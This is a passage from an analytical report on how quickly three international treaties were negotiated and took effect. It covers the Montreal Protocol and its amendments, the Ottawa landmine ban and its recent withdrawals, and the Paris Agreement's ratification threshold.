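The protocol originally covered five CFCs and three halons. It limits each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein told ADST that it limits both because the European Community wanted to control only production, while the United States and most other countries wanted to control consumption. The Community exported about 40 per cent of what it made, so under a limit on production alone its companies could have kept European customers supplied by exporting less, leaving importing countries short.

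Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out over dinner and beer that the only compromise was to limit both. Neither could propose it because each had instructions to hold firm, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Reinstein then had to overcome objections from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) during the final week in Montreal. The compromise also let producers in different countries pool their quotas, so that companies could close some plants and run the others near full capacity.

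The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on the list by adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In London in 1990, the parties replaced this test with a requirement that the majority include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the industrial ones. An adjustment binds even the parties that voted against it, normally six months after formal notification.

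To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. The London meeting used an adjustment to set a date for ending CFC use, which became binding on all parties in March 1991. The amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals, took effect 17 months later, in August 1992, and at first only for the states that had ratified it.

Expert panels tell the parties when a stricter limit is possible. Tolba set up four in 1988, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the last two later merged. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom held official posts under the protocol, say he protected the panels' findings from political censorship. He also put industry and military experts on the technology panel, preferring those whose organisations had promised to give up the chemicals. Delegates didn't have to take a chemical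 company's word that no substitute existed, because experts from its customers and competitors could check. Reinstein recalled turning round during the 1990 talks to ask company chemists whether two forms of a solvent were equally harmful. They told him only one damaged ozone.

Other provisions deal with countries that stay outside the treaty. If industrial countries gave up CFCs and South Korea didn't, Korean manufacturers could sell cheaper refrigerators everywhere. The protocol therefore bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. It also provides for restrictions on products that contain them, such as refrigerators, and for a study of whether to restrict products made with them, such as electronics. International trade rules forbid discrimination between countries in the same conditions, so negotiators exempted any non-party that could show it was taking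 equivalent action. Only Colombia used the exemption, according to Reinstein, and the parties never had to impose the restrictions because every country eventually joined.

Developing countries had different reasons for staying away. They used little of the chemicals and had not caused the damage, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem". The 1987 text allowed them ten extra years to meet the limits, as long as their annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms a head. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that some would still refuse to sign unless industrial countries paid much of their costs. In London the parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. South Korea, which had not come to Montreal, took part in London. It is hard to say whether it came because of the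 threat to its exports or the prospect of better terms.

### Tightening the limits, 1989 to 1992

In August 1989, eight months after the protocol took effect, Tolba proposed a total ban on ozone-depleting chemicals by 2005, the Los Angeles Times reported. The parties soon went further than he had proposed. The table shows the limits for industrial countries, omitting small exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries have later deadlines.

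| Meeting | CFCs | Halons | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 50% below 1986 levels from July 1998 | frozen at 1986 levels from 1992 | none |
| London, June 1990 | ended by 2000 | halved by 1995, ended by 2000 | carbon tetrachloride ended by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | ended by 1996 | ended by 1994 | both solvents ended by 1996; first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |
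| Kigali, October 2016 | no change | no change | HFCs cut by 85% by 2036 |

Consumption fell just as quickly. India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row*, an article apparently from 1992, predicted that by the end of that year industrial countries would consume half as much as in 1986. The 1987 text had given them until July 1998, so they would be more than five years early. Andersen and colleagues recount that in 1986, 79 environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years. Industrial countries agreed to almost exactly that in Copenhagen.

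The 1987 date was a compromise with reluctant European governments and may not have been anyone's honest forecast. Some delegates surely thought faster cuts were possible, and according to Meadows, the United States had argued for a 95 per cent reduction. But even Benedick, who had wanted strong controls, later said that the chemicals disappeared faster than any negotiator in Montreal "could have dreamed possible".

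A careful forecaster in September 1987 would also have lacked proof that CFCs were destroying ozone, which came the following March, and knowledge of the best substitutes, which were still in laboratories or had not occurred to anyone. But the forecaster could have known that the treaty had a quick procedure for responding to such news. Richard Smith, the chief American negotiator in London, considers this procedure decisive. In *Climate Change Negotiations* (Smith 2010), he credits the protocol's success to the process it started rather than to the original agreement.

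### Why substitutes came early, and why DuPont changed sides

In 1987 the EPA assembled experts from five countries to look for alternatives to CFCs. They estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If those prices are a fair guide to production costs, the replacements would have cost about $4 to $9 a kilogram to produce. The experts also pointed out that users could contain and recycle the chemicals they already had, which would be cheaper and faster.

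This estimate may have been accurate for the replacement chemicals, but most users found they didn't need them. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, users had switched to similar fluorine-based chemicals for only 15 per cent of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting substances. For the other 85 per cent, they had moved to a different technology, contained and reused the chemicals they had, or given up products they could do without. An estimate based on the price of a replacement chemical would therefore have greatly overstated the cost for most users.

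Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, because water leaves traces that can ruin a chip. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a replacement solvent from citrus fruit, while Nortel, IBM and Motorola re-examined their production processes and found ways to do without CFCs. Aerosols had followed the same pattern a decade earlier. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched with only government support. European companies denied that alternatives existed, even though European aerosols sold in the United States had been CFC-free since the American ban.

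The treaty probably encouraged this search. Before 1987, a company that developed a substitute risked having no customers, because CFCs were cheap and legal. Once governments had promised to halve the supply, customers needed something else. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. Benedick testified that solutions came much sooner and more cheaply than people had predicted, though he gave no figures for the overall cost. Duncan Brack of Chatham House, a British research institute, makes the same point about speed in Climate Home News. He adds that relatively few companies and countries produced the chemicals, which made the problem far easier to deal with than climate change.

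American industry had begun to change its position before the talks opened. In September 1986, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted the idea of international controls. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. Fear of domestic regulation was probably another reason. Since 1977, American law had allowed the EPA to restrict any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer. If it did so while Europe did nothing, American companies would lose sales to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind both.

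On 4 March 1988, the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the international panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the new science prompted the decision, but stopping was also easier for DuPont than for its rivals. Reinstein remembered that DuPont was already working on HCFCs and HFCs, the main chemical substitutes, while the British company ICI had no substitutes yet. He came to see the talks partly as a trade dispute between companies that could enter the market for substitutes and companies that had fallen behind.

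Some opponents of the treaty claimed that CFC producers had invented the ozone problem to sell new products as their patents expired. This doesn't fit the history, since the producers had spent much of the previous decade trying to discredit the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer. It seems more likely that DuPont's research made it possible for the company to stop making CFCs, and that the findings of March 1988 led it to do so sooner than planned. Whether governments would have cut CFCs without the treaty is a separate question about the protocol's depth.

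### The Kigali Amendment took seven years

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than the same mass of carbon dioxide. As manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs, HFC use grew by 10 to 15 per cent a year. In 2009 some governments proposed adding HFCs to the protocol. Brack recounts that the parties repeated the same arguments for seven years before they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016.

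Agreement on HFCs came slowly even though the protocol had the same panels, fund and procedures as in 1990, so these alone don't guarantee speed. Opponents objected that HFCs were a climate problem and had no place in an ozone treaty. China and India did not want to restrain their growing export industries. Several hot countries doubted that the alternatives would work in their climates, and many developing countries had only just begun to give up HCFCs. Better technology, promises of money and years of American diplomacy with Brazil, China and India gradually reduced the opposition.

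The amendment divides countries into groups with separate timetables. Industrial countries started cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their consumption by 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and the Gulf states have until 2028 to freeze theirs and until 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent. Brack expected the parties to bring these dates forward, as they had done for almost every earlier group of chemicals.

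By November 2026, ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Iran, Iraq and Qatar were among the 22 that had not.

### The ozone layer since then

The parties have eliminated more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they set out to control, but the chemicals last for decades in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, an international assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific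 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. When the 2026 hole peaked on 12 September, it was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for that time of year, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026). Weather caused much of the difference. Warm spells in the stratosphere limited the damage in 2025, while a sharp drop in temperature made it worse the following year.

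Illegal production has been a more serious problem. The parties had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its emissions should have declined steadily. In 2018, however, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using the banned chemical. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and their reports were wrong for several years before scientists detected the problem by measuring the air.

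There are similar doubts about HFC-23. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the emissions that countries report do not match estimates from atmospheric measurements.

Some damaging emissions are also legal. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue that continuing industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

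Money has also become harder to find. The protocol's technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower estimate and down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier years.

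## The landmine ban: going ahead without the major military powers

The Montreal Protocol included the main CFC producers from the start, but the governments behind the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, were prepared to go ahead without the United States, Russia and China. They left a forum in which every state had a veto, formed a group in which only supporters of a ban could vote, and agreed on a text less than a year after Canada proposed the treaty.

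Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. They can stay live for decades, so they often kill farmers and children long after the soldiers who laid them have gone. In 1992 six aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The Red Cross called for a total ban in 1994, and a year later Belgium became the first country to pass one into law, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017).

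### The failed review of 1996

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and one of its protocols already covered mines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention. The conference, which made decisions by consensus, opened in Vienna in 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

The review tightened the protocol. *Towards Ottawa* (Naidoo and McMillin, 1997) lists a ban on mines that detectors cannot find, an extension of the rules to civil wars, and a requirement that whoever lays a minefield clear or maintain it. But armies could still use other mines. The new text also covered only devices "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could claim that a mine was exempt because it had another main purpose. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, but the review could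 adopt one only by consensus.

Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall "widespread dismay" at the outcome and write that many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time. Both belonged to the Red Cross delegation in the later negotiations, so they were well placed to know, but they wrote this after the ban had succeeded.

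The other official forum was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the Chemical Weapons Convention had taken twelve years to negotiate. The Conference also required consensus. Its 61 members included Russia and China but not Angola or Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries. According to *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), all five permanent members of the Security Council were on record against a separate process, and several preferred to pursue a ban in one of these two forums. Campaigners had reason to expect that either forum would take many years.

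### Axworthy's challenge

As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban. Canada had only recently come to support one itself. Its foreign minister, André Ouellet, had wanted to restrict mines, but its defence minister had resisted. Collins recounts that the UN then mistakenly listed Canada among the countries that had stopped exporting mines, and that Ouellet used the error to argue that policy should match the list. In January 1996 the government announced a moratorium on producing, transferring and using mines.

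Supporters of a ban had also gained a military argument. In March 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, prepared with the help of serving and retired officers. It concluded that mines had not played a major part in deciding any of them, and that the harm they did to people far outweighed their limited usefulness. Sixteen senior American officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, telling the Senate that US commanders needed self-destructing mines until a replacement was available.

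Seventy-four states came to Ottawa on 3 October 1996, fifty of them as full participants and the rest as observers. The fifty, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed on a declaration calling for the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban but set no date. No treaty existed yet, but at the closing session Lloyd Axworthy, who had succeeded Ouellet as foreign minister, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign one.

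The UN Secretary-General, the president of the Red Cross and the ICBL endorsed the idea at once, and campaigners gave Axworthy a standing ovation. But in an account that Collins quotes, Robert Lawson, a Canadian official who worked on the issue, and his colleagues remembered "no shortage of critics within the diplomatic corps". These critics questioned both the haste and Canada's decision to act alone. Many who wanted a ban were sceptical too. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban by then, and Maslen and Herby say that success was "by no means certain".

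The Ottawa declaration supports Lawson and his colleagues' account of long odds, though they had a reason to exaggerate those odds, having beaten them. The governments at the meeting had just had a chance to name a date and had not done so. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, introduced by the United States, that urged states to finish a ban "as soon as possible" but again set no deadline. The vote was 155 to none with 10 abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*. Axworthy's invitation therefore went well beyond what most governments were willing to promise, although he insisted in 2017 that it had been "a well thought out strategy".

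### From a first draft to Oslo

Austria sent out a first draft in November 1996, only weeks after the challenge. The draft borrowed from the CCW review and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa then arranged meetings to discuss it. The attendance figures come from Maslen and Herby, except for Oslo, where they come from Naidoo and McMillin.

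| Meeting | Date | States attending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | February 1997 | 111 | comments on the first Austrian draft |
| Bonn | April 1997 | 121 | no agreement on verification |
| Brussels | June 1997 | 156 | 97 states promise to sign a ban by the end of the year |
| Oslo | September 1997 | more than 100 | adoption of the text |

Verification could easily have stalled the talks, as it had stalled those on chemical weapons. Some governments wanted arrangements for mines similar to those for chemical weapons. Others, including Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, replied that the treaty was mainly humanitarian and that detailed checks might keep states from joining. The Red Cross urged governments not to let the question delay the ban, pointing out that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons that had no verification provisions.

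The final text relies on yearly reports from each party to the UN, and a fact-finding mission can follow if other parties doubt a report. Leaving out an inspection system probably saved at least as much time as the voting rule did. Campaigners took over much of the checking. In 1998 they set up *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report on who makes, keeps and uses mines.

The drafters also gave way repeatedly on deadlines. The first draft gave parties one year to destroy their stockpiles, the second gave three, and delegates in Oslo settled on four. The time for clearing mined land went from five years to ten, with extensions for badly affected countries. Some delegates had objected that clearance could take decades, and states with millions of mines in the ground would have been very unlikely to join a treaty they were certain to break.

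The most important decision was to limit voting at the Oslo conference to states that had formally supported the Brussels declaration. All others, however powerful, could attend only as observers. Norway, the host, proposed that delegates try for consensus and, if that failed, decide by a two-thirds majority. Since the declaration already called for a complete ban on using, making, storing and transferring the mines, every voting state had accepted the main point before the conference opened, and governments that opposed the ban couldn't block the text.

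### The American requests

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the conference, the United States announced that it would take part. President Clinton had told the UN in 1994 that he wanted anti-personnel mines eliminated eventually, and his government did not want to be left out of a popular treaty. But it had three main requests: to keep its mines in Korea, where they were meant to slow an invasion from the North; to exempt about a million self-destructing mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines; and to delay the date the treaty took effect so that it could develop alternatives.

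Some Canadian officials seemed ready to compromise on Korea. Collins quotes one telling *Maclean's* in July that an exception for Korea was "the most they'll get out of this". Axworthy spoke of possible "transitional measures" there. Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaign groups, warned its members about attempts to gut the treaty. Its coordinator told a Canadian official, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!"

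In Oslo, delegates discussed the Korean exception at length and rejected it, along with the exemption for mixed systems. They considered a transition period that would let any state postpone its obligations, but the United States said the proposed version would not be enough for it to join early, and delegates dropped the idea. An American signature would have greatly strengthened the treaty, and some delegations would have made concessions to get it, but a concession that did not secure the signature was of little use to them.

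Most delegations also feared that one exception would lead to others. Another government had asked to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", and Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants. Delegates turned down both requests, so they were not singling out the United States.

The United States asked for another 24 hours to find support for its proposals. Canada backed the extension, and Mines Action Canada accused it of "selling out". When the United States found no support, it withdrew the proposals and said it could not sign. Clinton gave the protection of American troops abroad as the main reason. Under a consensus rule, he could have blocked the text or traded his consent for the exceptions he wanted.

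The conference benefited from enormous press attention after Diana, Princess of Wales, who had met mine victims in Angola and Bosnia that year, died the day before it opened. Maslen and Herby also credit the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, who finished the negotiations before the three weeks were up. The conference formally adopted the convention on 18 September 1997.

### Signatures and ratifications

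The best dated forecast for this treaty is from November 1997, when Naidoo and McMillin wrote that between 70 and 100 countries were expected to sign in December. On 3 and 4 December, 122 did, or 121 by Maslen and Herby's count. This modest surprise is more convincing than later statements that few people had expected so many signatures, because the forecast was in print beforehand. But the forecast was cautious, since 97 states had already promised in Brussels to sign.

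In October 1996, most diplomats would have been surprised to learn that the treaty would be signed by the end of 1997, but someone who had followed the talks through Brussels would not. By then, the strictness of the text may have been the greater surprise. In July 1997, a Canadian official still thought the Americans might get their exception for Korea, but the final text made no exceptions for them.

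Three states ratified the convention on the day they signed it. It would enter into force about six months after the 40th ratification. In the spring of 1998, when 11 states had ratified, Maslen and Herby hoped that it could take effect in early 1999. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than eighteen months after its adoption. This was quick but not extraordinary. The median in Mazzega's sample was 4.4 years, but many of the treaties on Milewicz and Snidal's list took no longer, counted in calendar years. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the landmine convention did not need 65 ratifications or an inspection body.

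The negotiation period stands out more, although its length also depends on the starting date. The treaty was adopted eleven and a half months after Axworthy's challenge, but more than four years after France requested a review in 1993. That review failed, but it had exposed the main disagreements before Axworthy issued his challenge.

### The states outside

Britain and France, which had opposed the separate process, joined the convention, but the other three permanent members of the Security Council, the United States, Russia and China, did not. By late 2025 there were 166 parties, and 31 states had stayed out, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Those 31 also included India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Myanmar, Vietnam and both Koreas. Many of these countries have tense borders or recent wars, which makes them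 the most likely to use mines.

The major military powers outside the convention also hold most of the remaining mines. States that haven't joined don't have to declare their stocks, so the figures are rough. Estimates from the early 2020s put their total at somewhat under 50 million mines, more than half of them Russian. Of the 162 states that are now parties, 157 report having no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

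Some early supporters expected the holdouts to follow soon. In May 1998 the United States said it would work towards signing by 2006, and Lawson cited this as evidence that the strategy was working. The United States has still not signed. The record on mines partly answers the broader question of whether an agreement can do much good without such states.

### Stockpiles, trade, use and casualties

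The convention's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Human Rights Watch counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, years after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Thirty-two parties have cleared all known mines from their land, including Oman in 2025 and Croatia in 2026. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing clearance by 2025, but only five states did so in that time, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

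Production has also fallen. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and by 2025 as many as 40 had stopped, including Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, none of which had joined the treaty. This suggests that the ban influenced some governments it did not bind, but it is hard to know how much, because mines were losing favour before the treaty. The United States suspended exports in 1992, the General Assembly called on other states to do the same a year later, and 18 producing countries adopted moratoria of some kind. The treaty probably helped make an existing decline in trade permanent.

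That restraint has weakened. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to its own 2022 policy. Iran has advertised mines for export. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

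In 2017 the convention's support unit still described new use of landmines as rare. Myanmar's army was an exception and had laid mines every year since *Landmine Monitor* began. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in February 2022, and Iran and North Korea have laid them along their borders. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups used mines in ten states that were parties to the convention. The convention obliges governments to suppress this use, but it has little influence over the groups, many of which build their own mines.

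Annual casualties have probably fallen since the 1990s, but we can't calculate by how much. A common estimate in the 1990s was 26,000 a year, but it was rough, and the later figures count only recorded cases. Researchers recorded 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. These recent counts also include people hurt by other unexploded weapons.

Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011. In 2025 Myanmar had 1,891 casualties of all kinds and Syria had 1,602, together about half the world total. Neither country has joined the treaty. Most of the increase in Syria came from civilians returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Countries that have joined also have casualties, because old mines keep killing people after a government gives up the weapons.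 Afghanistan, which is a party, had nearly 500, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

### Five states leave, and Ukraine tries to suspend

No state left the convention in its first 25 years. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave as well.

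The three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so all five states had left by late February 2026.

The armed forces of three of the five states had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. The Finnish military said in 2022 that anti-personnel mines were not a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that far more efficient weapons existed, and in December 2024 his Estonian counterpart told parliament that there was no need to leave at the time. A forecaster who relied on these statements at the end of 2024 would not have predicted the decision three months later. All five states had also condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine.

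The withdrawals could undo a good part of what the convention achieved. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number all parties together have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Lithuania and Latvia have also said they intend to make or buy mines.

Ukraine's position is different because it is at war. The convention lets a state leave six months after giving notice, but if the state is then in an armed conflict, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Mexico proposed such a clause in 1997, when some governments feared that states would leave just when the rules mattered most. Instead of withdrawing, Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines.

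Human Rights Watch and the ICBL say that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains fully bound. The convention's text and negotiating history support them. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and in Oslo several states tried and failed to get a wartime exception. Ukraine's practical case is easier to understand, since its enemy has never accepted the ban and mines Ukrainian territory on a vast scale. In its last official report, in April 2025, Ukraine still said that it did not make anti-personnel mines. In its 2026 report, the ICBL finds that Ukraine has since made and used them, including 3D-printed mines that it drops from drones.

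By November 2026 the convention had 162 parties, counting Ukraine. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026, during a conflict of its own. In *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged Lebanon's neighbours to join too.

### Two treaties that used the same method, and talks that did not

Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the Ottawa example closely. After CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway invited willing states to separate talks in February 2007. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. The United States, Russia and China did not join this treaty either.

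The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went through the United Nations, but its supporters chose a General Assembly conference that could decide by vote. The conference adopted the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, after only a few months of talks, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021. The method again produced a text quickly, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the parties have so far had none to give up.

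By contrast, governments have kept talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW, which now has 128 parties and still works by consensus. These weapons can select and attack targets without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules and had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. In November 2026, seven countries proposed to begin negotiating. After a week in Geneva, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

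Activists blamed Russia and the United States and noted that most countries favoured work towards a treaty. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the extension a significant achievement but said countries should start work at once on the strongest instrument they could get.

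The seven countries could try to take the negotiation elsewhere, as Canada did five months after the failed review of 1996. Four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico, belonged to the core group behind the landmine ban, so they have experience of doing this. They would find it harder to win over armies this time. In 1996 military officers could argue that mines had not decided any war in more than fifty years, but autonomous weapons are new, and the states that lead in developing them expect to need them.

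## The Paris Agreement: in force within eleven months

The Paris Agreement needed some of the world's largest polluters to join before it could take effect, unlike the landmine ban, which could go ahead without the United States, Russia and China. This was because the Paris text required ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention that together produced at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. States adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015 and met both conditions on 5 October 2016. It entered into force thirty days later, on 4 November, much earlier than most of its negotiators had thought likely.

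### From 2020 to "absolutely certain"

Negotiators intended the agreement to succeed the Kyoto Protocol, whose second round of targets ran until 2020. Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*, reports that until the penultimate draft, the text did not allow the agreement to start before then. The rule requiring ratification by at least 55 parties producing at least 55 per cent of global emissions made an earlier start possible. *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*, which the World Resources Institute published after the outcome was known, says insiders at the Paris conference had expected that ratification might take years.

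The best evidence from before the event is UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, a note of 7 April 2016 by lawyers at the climate convention's secretariat. They wrote that nobody could predict the date but that it was "conceivable" that the agreement would take effect before 2020. They worked through two early dates, 5 November 2017 and 4 November 2018, to show what each would mean for that year's climate conference, but did not do the same for the conference due in November 2016. They also warned that some of the preparatory work assumed a start in 2020. Dialogue Earth (2016) reported that same April that the UN thought the deal could take effect in 2017.

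The agreement entered into force a year and a day before the lawyers' earliest date. Maarten van Aalst, who directed the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, counted from 2020 and called it four years ahead of schedule in the Climate Centre's *Surge of global support sends #ParisAgreement over finish line in record time* (2016). That probably overstates the surprise. The year 2020 came from a plan, and lawyers use "conceivable" when they don't want to make a forecast, as van Aalst acknowledged. The 2017 and 2018 dates were only worked examples, but they show what informed officials thought was worth preparing for.

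Expectations then changed quickly. In the summer of 2016, the consultancy Climate Analytics added up governments' promises and found that 57 countries, with 59.88 per cent of emissions, intended to ratify by the end of the year. Only 22 states, with 1.08 per cent of emissions, had already ratified, according to Climate Home News' *Paris climate agreement set to become law this year* (2016). In September, The Hindu's *Will the Paris agreement be ratified by end of 2016?* (2016) still treated the question as open, while David Nabarro, an adviser to the UN Secretary-General, told reporters he was "absolutely certain" that the agreement would be ratified by then.

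Later that month Paula Caballero of the World Resources Institute said that entry into force in 2016 "took everyone by surprise", as quoted in PBS's *Paris Climate Agreement Expected to Go into Force by Year’s End* (2016). This fits what people expected in December 2015, but by the summer of 2016 the Climate Analytics projection indicated that the agreement would enter into force that year if governments kept their promises.

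Nobody seems to have published a probability for the agreement's entry into force on a prediction platform in 2016. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, posted a question about an American withdrawal, but only after that year's presidential election. The closest numerical forecast comes from a blog. Unusual Predictions' *Paris Climate Deal Binding* (26 November 2015) gave a 20 per cent chance that the Paris talks would produce a legally binding agreement that included the United States. This was one person's guess about adoption rather than entry into force, and whether the predicted event happened is debatable, since the Paris Agreement is a binding treaty with non-binding emission targets.

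### How the emissions added up

To apply the 55 per cent condition, the UN fixed each country's share of emissions using the most recent figures that governments had reported by the day of adoption. It used these figures solely for this purpose (UNFCCC 2016). Some were old. China's share of 20 per cent was based on 2005 figures, while Yeo cites an estimate of 27 per cent for 2014. The American share was 18 per cent, compared with an estimated 15. With current data, the two countries would have counted for about 42 per cent instead of 38, so the old figures made the condition slightly harder to meet.

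| Date in 2016 | Who joined | Share added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 22 states, many of them small islands | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 September | China and the United States | 38.0% | about 39% |
| 21 September | 31 countries at a UN event | about 9% | 47.8% |
| 2 October | India | 4.1% | about 52% |
| 5 October | the European Union, seven of its members, Canada and others | about 7% | 58.8% |

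The number of parties was never a serious obstacle. It passed 55 on 21 September, when the emissions total was still seven percentage points short. *Briefing on signing and ratification of the Paris agreement* (2016), published in April by CAN Europe, a coalition of environmental groups, had already identified the emissions requirement as the likely barrier.

No single country could veto the agreement, but China and the United States came close to having a joint veto. If both had stayed out, the remaining countries would have accounted for 62 per cent of global emissions, seven points more than the agreement needed to take effect. Russia, with about 8 per cent, could then have blocked it alone. Once China and the United States had joined, the agreement needed only other countries accounting for about 17 per cent.

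The European Union accounted for about 12 per cent of global emissions, but only the emissions of members that had finished ratifying at home could count. The seven that had done so (Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia) added just under five percentage points. Without them the total on 5 October would have been about 54 per cent.

### Why governments hurried

The evidence is strongest for the joint step by China and the United States, because its effect can be calculated. If either had waited, the total on 5 October would have been around 40 per cent. By mid-April, both governments had announced that they would ratify that year. According to SimplySwitch (2016), Zhang Gaoli, China's vice-premier, promised to finish the domestic procedures before the G20 summit in Hangzhou in September. The two countries joined the day before the summit opened.

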